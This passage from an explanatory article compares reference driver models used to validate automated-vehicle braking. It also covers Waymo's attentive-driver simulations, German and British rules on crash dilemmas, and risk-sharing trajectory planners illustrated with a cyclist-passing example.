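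Model 1 reacted in 34 of the 38 cases. It braked later than the human driver in 27 of them, and its median delay relative to the driver across all 34 was half a second. It crashed in three cases, about one in eight of the 24 that would have ended in a collision without any braking. Model 2 never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human driver in 28 of the 38 cases, by more than two seconds in five of them. It once braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

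Model 1 crashed when the other car moved sideways quickly. The model takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, whether the other car is drifting at 0.5 m/s or 1.5 m/s. In an ordinary lane, the slower car has barely crossed the line by then, but the faster one is already more than a metre over it. People in rear-end conflicts, by contrast, respond sooner when the threat is more urgent.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to model 1. Every driver in the sample had avoided a crash, so a model could only do as well or worse. But crashes made up less than half a per cent of the cut-ins the sample came from, so leaving them out probably changed little. The timing is more doubtful, because Olleja and colleagues counted a driver's response from the moment the car slowed at 0.2 m/s². Lifting a foot off the accelerator can slow a car that much, so some of the half-second may be time that drivers spent moving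 to the brake, though this would not explain the three crashes.

Olleja and colleagues also think the drivers were probably average or worse. Two-thirds were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed American drivers. A model of a competent and careful driver should therefore have responded sooner than most of them. Olleja and colleagues conclude that model 1 does not represent such a driver and that model 2 is too sensitive.

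Their results matter for safety because a lenient benchmark could pass a car that crashes where ordinary people would not. An overly strict one is less dangerous, but it could push manufacturers towards cars that brake whenever a neighbouring car drifts. European researchers are still working on better models. In August 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* reported that the EU project BERTHA had developed models meant to represent the variety of human drivers.

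### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo built a reference model of an unimpaired driver who always has her eyes on the conflict. It estimated the model's response times from recordings of real drivers. As in the accumulation models of braking, these times are shorter when evidence of danger builds up faster.

In 2022 Scanlon and other Waymo researchers used computer reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, to test this driver in place of the one who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The simulated driver prevented 62.5 per cent of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent. Waymo's own software prevented 75 per cent and reduced the risk by 93 per cent.

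These figures suggest that steady attention alone would have saved many of the people who died. The figures probably overstate how much better the model is than a typical driver, because the sample contains only emergencies in which a real driver failed. Olleja and colleagues' sample has the opposite bias, since every driver in it succeeded. Olleja and colleagues recommend testing reference models on crashes as well as near-crashes, which would help with both biases.

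Comparing the model with Waymo's software avoids this bias, because both were tested on the same crashes. But the difference between them is only one crash in eight, and one suburb has few fatal crashes to reconstruct. Waymo also designed both the software and the model. The model's attentive driver is still a demanding standard, since real drivers are sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

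### Rules on whom to hit

Reference drivers that only brake don't choose between victims. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) calls the situations in Regulation 157 ethically straightforward, because everyone involved benefits if the car avoids the collision. Germany has gone further and made rules for cases in which someone will be hit whatever the car does.

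A German government ethics commission published 20 rules in 2017. According to rule 8, a true dilemma between one life and another depends too much on the particular situation for programmers to settle it in advance in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. The commission compares this with a human driver who kills one person to save several. Under German law she acts unlawfully, but she is not necessarily culpable. A judge decides this afterwards, knowing the circumstances, and the commission doubts that anyone could turn such a verdict into a general instruction for software.

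Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender or physical condition. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable under the rule. People who help create traffic risks are barred from sacrificing those who do not.

The last sentence would probably settle the case of the truck and the pedestrian. The man on the verge did not create the risk, so a car should not drive onto the verge to save its passengers, even if there are five of them. The rule is less helpful when one person and five people are all in the road. Steering towards the one person reduces the number of injuries, but it looks very much like offsetting victims.

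Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving sets binding rules for vehicles that drive without a human driver in approved areas. Their accident-avoidance systems must give human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The law therefore forbids a manufacturer to use the strong preference for sparing the young that participants showed in the Moral Machine experiment, however many people share it. It doesn't explicitly address whether the number of people may count.

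Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has no such rule about victims. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, with the aim that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will make roads in Great Britain safer. A car with a good overall safety record could meet this standard even if it followed a rule that Germany forbids, such as choosing whom to hit by age. The principles could still rule this out, because it is hard to imagine a careful driver choosing that way. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

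The British standard also depends on what careful and competent drivers do, so the dispute over Regulation 157 matters there too. If regulators used model 1 to represent such a driver, a collision after the cut-in at 18 metres would count as unpreventable. If they used a model that reacted half a second faster, the manufacturer would have to prevent that collision.

UN working groups have drafted wider rules for automated driving that would require manufacturers to present a structured safety case and keep monitoring their vehicles on the road. Regulation 157 continues alongside this work. In September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain and Germany proposed changing its checks on whether a manufacturer's safety management remains adequate after approval.

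### Avoiding the choice

Many dilemmas begin with an earlier choice of speed or position. Goodall describes a concept from robotics called an inevitable collision state, in which a crash will follow whatever the vehicle does next. A planner can check each path and reject those that lead into such a state. This can't prevent every crash, since a car waiting at a red light with traffic all round it can't escape a distracted truck driver coming up behind.

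A small change in speed can still make a large difference. In the cut-in example, suppose the automated vehicle had slowed from 108 to 97 km/h because the next lane was moving slowly. The gap would shrink by 7 metres a second instead of 10. Even model 1, the slowest of the three drivers, would need only 13.3 of the 18 metres and would avoid the collision.

Speed and position also determine who bears the risk in ordinary traffic. Moving away from a cyclist makes her safer but brings the car closer to oncoming vehicles.

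Goodall suggests comparing paths using the expected-utility formula, with the severity of each harm in place of its utility. He considers estimating the probabilities the hardest technical problem and assigning the severities the hardest moral one. The formula doesn't account for how the risk is shared, so a path that puts nearly all of it on one cyclist can score better than one that spreads slightly more risk over three people.

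*An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger et al., 2023) also considers how risk is distributed. For each path, the planner multiplies each person's chance of a collision by the expected harm. It then combines five principles: keep the total risk low, prioritize whoever is worst off, treat people equally, consider who is responsible for a risk, and reject paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk.

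With invented risks, in chances of death per million, two ways of passing a cyclist might look like this:

| | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Move towards the oncoming lane | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 4 |

A planner that minimises total risk passes close to the cyclist. If it also adds w times the highest individual risk, passing close scores 10 + 8w and moving out scores 11 + 4w, so it moves out whenever w is more than a quarter. Someone has to choose w, and the choice affects every cyclist the car passes, even though it will never hit most of them.

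Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. On real roads, its decisions would depend on estimates of very small probabilities. If the planner in the example estimated the cyclist's risk at half its true value, passing close to her would appear to have a total risk of 6 and a highest risk of 4, and would look better than moving out for any positive w. A fair rule for sharing risk therefore gives little protection to people whose risks the car consistently underestimates.

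Designers must also weigh risk against getting people where they want to go. The car could stay behind the cyclist, and a planner that only minimized risk might never start a trip. The maximum acceptable risk lets designers allow some danger, but they must decide how much to allow.

Suryana and colleagues asked 18 specialists in automated driving about a car that comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The car's passenger is on the way to an important meeting. Double yellow lines forbid overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty. The specialists consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the traffic rule. Suryana and colleagues propose that a car may depart from a rule when following it strictly would undermine important values. The study can't establish that the public would agree, because it had only 18 participants, recruited partly through the researchers'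 own contacts.
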